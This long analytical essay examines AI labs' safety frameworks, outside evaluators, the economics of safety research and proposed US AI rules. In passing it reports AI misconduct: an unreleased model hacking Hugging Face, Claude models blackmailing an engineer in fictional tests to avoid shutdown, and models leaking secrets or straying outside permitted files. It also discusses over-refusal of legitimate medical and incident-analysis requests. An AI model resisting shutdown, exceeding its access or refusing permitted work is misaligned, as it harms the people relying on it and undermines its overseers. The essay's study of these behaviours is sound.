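### OpenAI and Google DeepMind also look to their competitors

In April 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its framework's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of another change, which made it voluntary to test for the ability to spread disinformation. Google DeepMind's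 2025 framework similarly makes the company's adoption of some protections depend partly on whether other developers adopt them.

Such clauses are reasonable for each company alone, but if every lab may relax its safeguards once another does, one reckless release could weaken safeguards across the industry. OpenAI's conditions reduce that risk, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Anthropic has also promised to match better safeguards at other labs, so one lab's improvement could spread too, if it is cheap enough.

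In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Then, on August 7, OpenAI decided that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in training the company's latest models for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

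These are the most expensive safety measures described so far, and OpenAI would hardly have needed them for publicity alone. It is harder to tell how much the framework contributed. OpenAI cites both the break-in and the Critical threshold as reasons, and a company whose model had just hacked another business would probably tighten security without any written policy. OpenAI's restraint was also limited. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly stronger protections.

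Like Anthropic, OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework as its models approached the highest thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the existing text dated from 2023. OpenAI presented the rewrite as a way to cover more of the training process. That could make the rules stricter, depending on what OpenAI must do when a model crosses a threshold and whether it can proceed without doing so.

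Other reports raise doubts about how much influence OpenAI's safety staff had. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the framework did too little to make executives act on those warnings in time.

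The law now covers part of what these frameworks promise. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it follows new rules in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic has a similar one. The frameworks helped inspire some of those rules, so they can't have fully pre-empted regulation. But as in the chemical industry, once the law starts to require good behavior, it is harder to credit a voluntary program for it.

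### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that a company developing frontier models should have:

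1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

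The accord's structure improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. Problems can reach the board through people who didn't build the model, and an outsider has to look at the controls. However, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Most of the accord is a process standard, so an auditor could confirm that a company has the right teams and committees without finding out whether its models are safe. Audits of this kind had no detectable effect on emissions in the chemical industry. One part of the accord comes closer to an outcome standard. It says companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. Outsiders could count such incidents and see whether they become rarer. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents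 before they signed. But the count would depend on companies continuing to report them, and a company that monitors its models more closely may find more.

The signatories also seemed to want different things from the accord. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Its text allows for later laws, so Congress could treat it as a first draft of regulation or as a reason not to pass any. In the second case, the accord would have pre-empted stricter rules, even if some signatories wanted them.

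Even if the accord doesn't slow the race, as Gan predicts, it could make each step of development safer. That depends heavily on how much the outside evaluators can see.

### How much outside evaluators can see

A company that lets outsiders inspect its work takes a commercial risk, since they may see unreleased models or find something embarrassing. It can reduce that risk by limiting what they see or publish, but every limit makes their findings less useful to everyone else.

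Anthropic was the first of the two companies to pledge embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with about the same access as an employee. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

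OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge on September 12 by promising the same. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

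The projects are quite narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

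| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR | METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Company's rights over reports | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

OpenAI has more evaluators, but Anthropic's terms are better suited to finding unexpected problems, because an evaluator with employee-like access can follow a lead from one team to another without negotiating first, as a fixed scope would require. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short, but praises the choice of organizations and accepts that it may satisfy the White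 House accord, the commitment OpenAI mentioned. This suggests that the accord requires little of an outside evaluator.

By early December, the limits on the project had apparently become a problem. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, according to Apollo, OpenAI narrowed the project, so Apollo might not be able to tell whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo had insisted on the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Without that disclosure, readers could wrongly conclude from a lack of findings that there were no problems.

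These arrangements are too new to have produced evidence about harm. They are a fairly informative signal, because a company with a lot to hide would have more to lose from them. The signal is weaker the more control the company has over scope and publication.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, about a month before the pilots began, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

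OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

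Parts of both accounts could be true. If the researchers gave METR information that OpenAI considered confidential, they may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their job required. An AI company needs some confidentiality rules, because an evaluator's staff could leak details of an unreleased model. But a vague rule, or one that managers enforce only against critics, would let a company control what evaluators learn without refusing them access.

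Whichever account of the dismissals is right, other employees who aren't sure what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI's terms for the November pilots include a section on employees' discussions with the assessors, and METR is one of the four organizations taking part. If its reports describe how freely staff talked, they will be better evidence of any such effect than either side's account of the dismissals.

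## Whether AI safety research pays the company that does it

Letting outside evaluators question a lab's staff burdens the lab and mostly benefits other people. Safety research can benefit the lab more, because the lab can sell some of the results. The shortfall in safety spending that Tsoy's model predicts should therefore be small for research that customers notice and large for research that mainly protects people who aren't customers.

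### Who gets the benefit

Customers notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a company that solved such "hallucinations" would gain a large advantage, because unreliability keeps businesses from using AI where mistakes are expensive. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favors compulsory insurance for catastrophes but expects competition to deal with most of the frequent, visible failures without it.

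Better safeguards can also help a company sell its product. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), users complained that Anthropic's first Fable model refused too many legitimate requests. In September 2026, Anthropic released a version that it said would interfere with medical and biology questions 85% less often. That figure doesn't show whether the new safeguards still stop dangerous requests. If they do, Anthropic's research made the product safer for the same money and more pleasant to use. If Anthropic merely loosened the safeguards, it gave up some safety to increase sales.

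Research that a lab publishes also helps its rivals. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its older models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The team first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which cut misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%.

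The most efficient training data instead showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the AI giving advice. Reducing misbehavior to about 1% took 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) of this data, compared with 85 million of the earlier kind. Kutasov and colleagues list the steps for making the data and report which one matters most. When they skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehavior was 19%.

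A competitor could try this method cheaply. It would need its own statement of values and a model good enough to rewrite the answers, and the method might work less well on a different model. But the competitor wouldn't have to repeat Anthropic's failed attempts, which are often the expensive part of research.

Safety research on rare catastrophes is the hardest kind to sell. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a study on confining knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses to separate parts of a model, which a company can switch off. If this method prevents a pandemic, most of the people it saves will never have paid Anthropic anything. Anthropic might still earn money from it, for example by selling the complete model to biologists it has vetted.

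Suppose a research program costs $300 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The program is worth $1 billion a year to society. But if the company running it is worth $100 billion, its owners can't lose more than that in the disaster, so the program saves them at most $100 million a year. They would be better off without it unless they cared about other people or could make money from the research some other way.

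Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's filing for its share sale plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about risks to anyone other than investors. This omission shows how little of the harm to outsiders appears in the figures investors use to value the company. It isn't strong evidence about what Anthropic's managers care about, because a prospectus is supposed to warn investors.

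### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also take credit for safety improvements that would have happened anyway. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how often safety benchmarks allow this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that varied most between models. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores.

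They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For *n* models, if *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%.

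| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, race or gender | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
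| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

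An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high. A chatbot that repeats fewer medical myths is safer to consult, whatever caused the change. But if any larger model would have improved as much, the company's safety research didn't reduce the risk, and a rival can catch up by training a larger model. To find out whether a technique works, researchers should apply it to one model and compare the results before and after, because a correlation across models can't settle that.

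More recent tests have mostly measured how models behave rather than what they know, and capability predicts those scores poorly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) put models under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest. The correlation between computing power and honesty was about −60%. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between models' general quality and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions.

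Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that more knowledgeable models completed more tasks but were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The link between knowledge and these harmful acts weakened greatly when they expanded the sample from 21 models to 40, so it may not be general. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on which company had made them. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), for example, two Claude models scored 83 to 85 for staying within the files they had permission to use, while a Gemini model scored about 32. These comparisons don't show what caused the differences, but they suggest that some labs have made their models safer in ways that rivals can't match just by building a bigger model.

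Buyers would struggle to identify the safer lab from published scores. Wang and colleagues found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. On the main measure of one benchmark, a program that labeled everything "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks it reviewed reduce safety to pass or fail, so a trivial mistake can count as much as a disastrous one. Companies can also train models for a particular test. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios resembling their blackmail test, the scores improved but behavior on separate audits did not.

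### What users say they would pay for

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Zou works for Profound, a vendor of AI marketing tools. Respondents repeatedly chose between two hypothetical subscriptions with different prices and privacy terms. Each extra dollar a month lowered the chance that they chose a plan by about 1 percentage point, and a promise that no human would read their conversations raised it by 11.6 points. Zou calculated more exactly that this promise was worth $11.20 a month to respondents, and that a promise not to train on their conversations was worth $2.97.

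People often overstate how much they would pay, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The preference against having humans read conversations can also conflict with safety, because companies can catch misuse by reading suspicious ones, so customers might pay to avoid some safety practices.

Privacy is also different from preventing disasters. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in four countries to choose between AI systems designed around different ethical principles. Avoiding harm came fifth of 11, behind privacy, fairness, transparency and trust. Replacing solidarity, the least popular principle, with privacy raised the odds that people chose a system by about 25%, compared with about 15% for avoiding harm. Avoiding harm mattered more in medicine and less in bank lending. The largest group, 47% of participants,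 had no particular preference except for responsibility. The study didn't include prices, so it can't put a dollar value on these preferences.

Safeguards may even make the users who run into them think less of the company. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people judged a chatbot's responses mainly by whether they met expectations and seemed compliant, and much less by the motive behind the request, so a sensible refusal can still annoy the user.

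Trust may be more valuable than any single feature, but it hadn't made Claude the market leader. Among Zou's respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more. Of Claude's users, 76% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. Only 7% of users relied mainly on Claude, against 58% for ChatGPT. Claude's share was much higher for coding, at 33%, which suggests many people chose it because it was good at a particular job.

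### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for "all lawful purposes" because it objected to mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon canceled its contract with Anthropic and designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was about usage policy, not research, but it is the clearest case of a lab losing and gaining customers over a public stand on safety.

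Consumers responded quickly, and Claude passed ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time, according to research firm Sensor Tower's figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's free active users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year. Some of that growth came before the dispute, and free users don't bring in subscription revenue. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

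The loss of government business may have been narrower than it first looked. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei believed the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Still, Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing lists the dispute among the risks to its business.

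OpenAI adopted much of Anthropic's position within days. Hours after Anthropic lost its contract, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal with what Axios described as similar limits. After a backlash, it added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to The Online Citizen's *Claude stays No. 1 on US App Store* (2026). A reputation for having given up a contract over a principle is harder for a rival to copy than the principle's wording.

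### Restricting Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills. Anthropic gave access only to invited organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. In June it added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

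A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards. It has kept the two levels of access. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes both as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

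The security argument for restricting access to a model that finds software flaws is that it gives the software's maintainers time to write and install repairs before attackers can use the model too. LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* reports that participants found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Mozilla fixed 271 in its Firefox browser. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, perhaps without similar safeguards, so even a temporary restriction could help.

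Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, cites Verizon's finding that companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited by attackers, and typically took 43 days. The public got Fable about nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. That was long enough for an organized company to make many fixes, but the slowest fixes would have taken much longer.

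The restriction also had commercial advantages. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities. Fortune (2026) noted that holding the model back could pay off in the long run for Anthropic, which was then valued at about $380 billion and reportedly preparing to sell shares. The company also got its model into organizations that run essential services, where it might later win large contracts. But it gave up sales of its best model for two months while rivals were catching up.

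Provos, a security engineer, got similar results from weaker models with a good system for directing them, and so doubts that the model was exceptional. Provos also accuses Anthropic of changing its emphasis to suit its interests. When Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards, export controls briefly forced the models offline. Anthropic then stressed that less capable models could reproduce the researchers' findings. But those findings were mostly minor flaws that people already knew about, so Anthropic could say without contradicting itself that they were easy to find and that Mythos could find much harder ones.

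Provos also argues that restrictions on cheaper rivals would protect Anthropic's high prices. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, while GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost $1.40 and $4.40. Fable may be a better model, so the gap doesn't show that restricting Mythos raised prices. Comparing Mythos with Fable would be more revealing. If vetted customers paid more for Mythos than for Fable, and the difference was far greater than the cost of vetting them, Anthropic would be profiting from the restriction itself.

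Safeguards can also send customers to competitors. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, commercial AI models refused to analyze the evidence, so the company ran GLM 5.2 on its own computers instead. A vetting program reduces this problem only if defenders can get approval before they need it.

Both accounts of Mythos are plausible, and both could be true. The strongest evidence for the security account is the number of flaws that participants fixed because of their early access, and the Mozilla figure is good initial evidence of this. Evidence that attackers could already find such flaws with other models would weaken the security account.

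### How long an advantage could last

A research advantage is worth more the longer rivals take to copy it. Suppose a safety improvement costs $60 million to develop and earns an extra $10 million a month until rivals copy it. If they take nine months, the company makes $30 million. If it publishes the method and they take three months, it loses $30 million. Publishing would have to bring $60 million in other benefits, such as easier hiring, to be as profitable as secrecy.

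PitchBook's investor research report *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, so between a quarter and a half of it would remain after a year. Anthropic's forecast for rivals to Mythos covers about the same period. Neither estimate is specifically about safety research, but together they suggest that an unpublished technique for making models more reliable might protect a lab for around a year. A published recipe that takes as few resources as the one in *Teaching Claude Why* would probably protect it for a few months at most.

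Safeguards could give a company a longer-lasting advantage if it keeps improving them. A lab with many users sees more attempts to get around its filters and can use those attempts to train better filters. A rival that copied the filters once would soon have an outdated version. This advantage depends on the lab having more or better data than its competitors, which favors large companies whether or not they were the most careful.

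The most durable moat would come from customers who have built a trusted model into their work. PitchBook argues that switching costs outlast any benchmark lead, because companies have built Anthropic's coding tool deeply into their software development and compliance systems. Safety research can help win such customers, especially where an error would be expensive. After that, much of the moat comes from the trouble of changing suppliers. It would last for some time even if a rival became safer, but a serious accident could end it much sooner.

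Research on preventing catastrophes gives a lab little protection from competitors. Customers can't easily tell when a disaster has been prevented, and these methods do the most good when every competitor uses them.

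## Proposed AI safety rules and their effect on competitors

A law can make every competitor adopt the same protections, including those that no lab could profit from developing alone. It can also favor a lab that already does what the law requires. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for a US law on frontier AI is a good case for studying both effects because it is detailed.

### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules concern four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

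A covered developer would have to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify each year that it had done so
- publish a risk report at least every six months, and a "system card" on the tests and risks of each significantly more capable model
- report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them
- give an independent evaluator its unredacted reports and access to its most capable models, and let the evaluator publish a review
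- protect its model weights and regularly test its own defenses
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against those who report them

Anthropic proposes fining developers that skip an evaluation, fail to publish their framework or hide an incident. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, but Anthropic doesn't suggest a percentage.

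Anthropic offers options for stopping dangerous models but does not firmly recommend any. An agency could bar a developer from releasing further covered models until the developer corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on listed violations rather than its own view of the risk.

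In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei compares the system he wants to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He argues that the government should be able to block a model that fails to meet high safety standards. A company that needs approval before release can't set its own release schedule, as it could if it only had to publish reports.

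Anthropic has since gone further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### Provos's case that the rules are a moat

Provos argues that safety becomes a moat when the law makes a lab's existing safety operation a condition of releasing a model. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and lobbyists. A cheaper competitor can avoid these costs unless a law requires it to build the same operation before selling anything comparable.

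Provos argues that exempting small labs doesn't weaken this argument, because small labs don't threaten Anthropic. The rules start to apply at about the point where a challenger becomes a serious competitor, and the $1 billion spending test could apply to a company before it had any revenue. Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on what models can do, since training keeps getting cheaper. That would bring more companies under the law.

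Among competitors, Provos worries most about cheap open models such as GLM and Kimi, which anyone can download. The financial thresholds may exempt their Chinese developers for now, so two equally capable models could face different rules. Closing that gap would mean restricting foreign open models. Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, so the government would have to limit hosting or commercial use in the United States. Those limits would take a cheap option away from law-abiding American companies without stopping attackers abroad from using it.

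Provos also points to the timing. Anthropic's revised policy left stronger safeguards to collective action. Four months later, the company proposed a law that would provide that action, modeled on its existing procedures.

Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency could act if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the developer's safeguards in place. Anthropic can put filters between its model and the public, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. The same model might therefore pass as a paid service but fail as a download, however much its developer spent on compliance. The law would be working as intended if the model could really help someone make a biological weapon, but if the danger were exaggerated, it would remove the cheapest competition without making anyone safer.

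Provos thinks the biological danger is uncertain, and cites an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Those percentages represent roughly four and five people, too few to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The models also dated from mid-2025. Provos would rather control the physical steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Anthropic also recommends screening, but its proposals for controlling models are more detailed.

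The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, thinks a moat can result even if the safety advocates are sincere. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and the established labs the bootleggers.

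R Street argues that labs have a strong reason to seek protection from competition, because the price of AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023 and five or six companies keep overtaking one another. It would rely on private standards bodies and insurers instead of regulators, because it expects any that give false assurances to lose customers. But private certifiers can compete by being lenient. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random. The timber industry's own label in Chile had weak results, which gives some reason to share that worry.

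### How well the replies answer Provos

Small firms are exempt from the proposed rules, but Provos's complaint is about well-funded challengers, which the exemption doesn't help. Anthropic has widened the exemption over time. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* reports that Anthropic's July 2025 proposal suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, a fifth of the later figure. A company that wanted to burden startups would probably not have raised the threshold. However, the proposed duties also became heavier between the two versions.

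A better reply is that the largest developers would bear much of the burden. Fines would grow with revenue, and the lab with the most capable model would usually face new dangers first. Anthropic also left out two things a company would probably want if it were writing rules for its own convenience. Compliance wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, and Congress wouldn't override state AI laws unless the federal rules were at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures.

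OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how danger would be measured or how assessors would qualify. A single national rule would save every large developer money, whether or not it improved safety.

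The third reply is that a careful lab may want common rules because slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the AI race. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. But a company protecting its lead would ask for the same thing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A common slowdown could preserve that lead, although a cap on the pace of development would restrict the leader first.

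### What compliance would cost

In a market with two firms, a rule that raises costs per unit benefits the leader only if the rival's costs rise by more than twice as much as the leader's. Applying that condition requires separating costs that grow with sales from fixed costs, and knowing which firms have already paid the fixed costs.

| Requirement | How the cost grows | Who already pays |
|---|---|---|
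| Safety framework and risk reports | Mostly fixed | Anthropic; other large labs in part |
| System cards and tests for dangerous capabilities | With each new model | Most large labs |
| Independent evaluation | With each review | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Protecting model weights | With staff, data centers and outside partners | Large labs, to varying degrees |
| Filters and monitoring, where needed to control a risk | With use of the model | Anthropic, OpenAI and some others |
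| Waiting for approval, if a law required it | With the sales lost each month | Nobody under this proposal yet |

Only filters and monitoring clearly add to the cost of each answer a model gives. If Anthropic would run its filters anyway, a rule requiring them adds nothing to its cost per answer, so any increase for a rival meets the condition. This is the best economic support for Provos's argument. However, some of Anthropic's main competitors already use similar filters, so their costs wouldn't rise much either. Anthropic also might not keep every safeguard without a law, given how much it loosened its own policy in February, and a rule that stops it from dropping one would add to its costs.

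Fixed costs help the leader only if they drive a competitor out or keep one from entering. Suppose complying costs every covered company $30 million a year. That is 6% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.06% for one earning $50 billion. Even so, a company that spends $1 billion a year on research probably won't quit because its costs rise by 3%.

Published estimates of compliance costs are scarce, and Anthropic's framework doesn't include one. In 2025, the policy analyst Will Rinehart asked several AI models how much staff time an early version of New York's RAISE Act would require. Their first-year estimates ranged from roughly 1,000 to 2,800 hours. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $560,000, or about 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. These are chatbots' guesses about paperwork, so they are weak evidence, but the paperwork would be a moat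 only if the true cost were far higher.

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later, so the estimate doesn't apply to frontier labs. There seems to be no good public estimate of what California's SB 53 costs developers.

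Waiting for approval could cost a challenger much more than paperwork. Suppose its model would earn $100 million a month for ten months before a better one replaced it. A three-month wait would cost it $300 million, ten times the $30 million in compliance costs. An established lab would also have to wait to release new models, but it could keep selling its old ones.

How much a safety law protects established labs from competitors depends heavily on whether it requires approval before release and how quickly evaluators work. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist. If only a few organizations qualify as evaluators and established labs already keep them busy, a newcomer may have to wait. The public funding and government evaluator that Anthropic proposes could shorten the wait, but only if they were in place before approval became mandatory.

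A less noticed part of the framework could protect leading labs more directly. Anthropic wants covered developers to have channels for reporting unauthorized distillation to the government and to one another. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which is a cheap way to copy its abilities. Reporting it could stop someone from copying a dangerous ability without its safeguards. It would also help a leading lab prevent competitors from catching up cheaply, even when the copied abilities were harmless.

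### Which labs supported existing laws

Several of the proposed duties resemble ones already in law. The table lists the terms of the California and New York laws as passed, along with the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | Main threshold | Largest fine | Positions of the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ training operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU commitments instead |
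| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to California's after amendments | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final version but also wanted a federal law |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the voluntary code for complying with it; xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta refused |

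Amodei says that Anthropic also helped pass an Illinois law, SB 315, in early 2026. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this list of supported laws is a way of showing investors that Anthropic has a head start on compliance. It may well have one, but California's largest fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to follow most of the state's rules, so the state laws are unlikely to have pushed any competitor out.

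A lab's size doesn't reliably predict whether it supports safety rules. Meta could easily afford to follow the EU code but refused to sign it, while Mistral, a much smaller French company, signed. Both had released open models, so that doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic didn't support every draft. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticized an early version of the RAISE Act, partly because its fines could endanger smaller companies. OpenAI's position was also mixed, because its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against the act's sponsor.

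### When joint restraint looks like collusion

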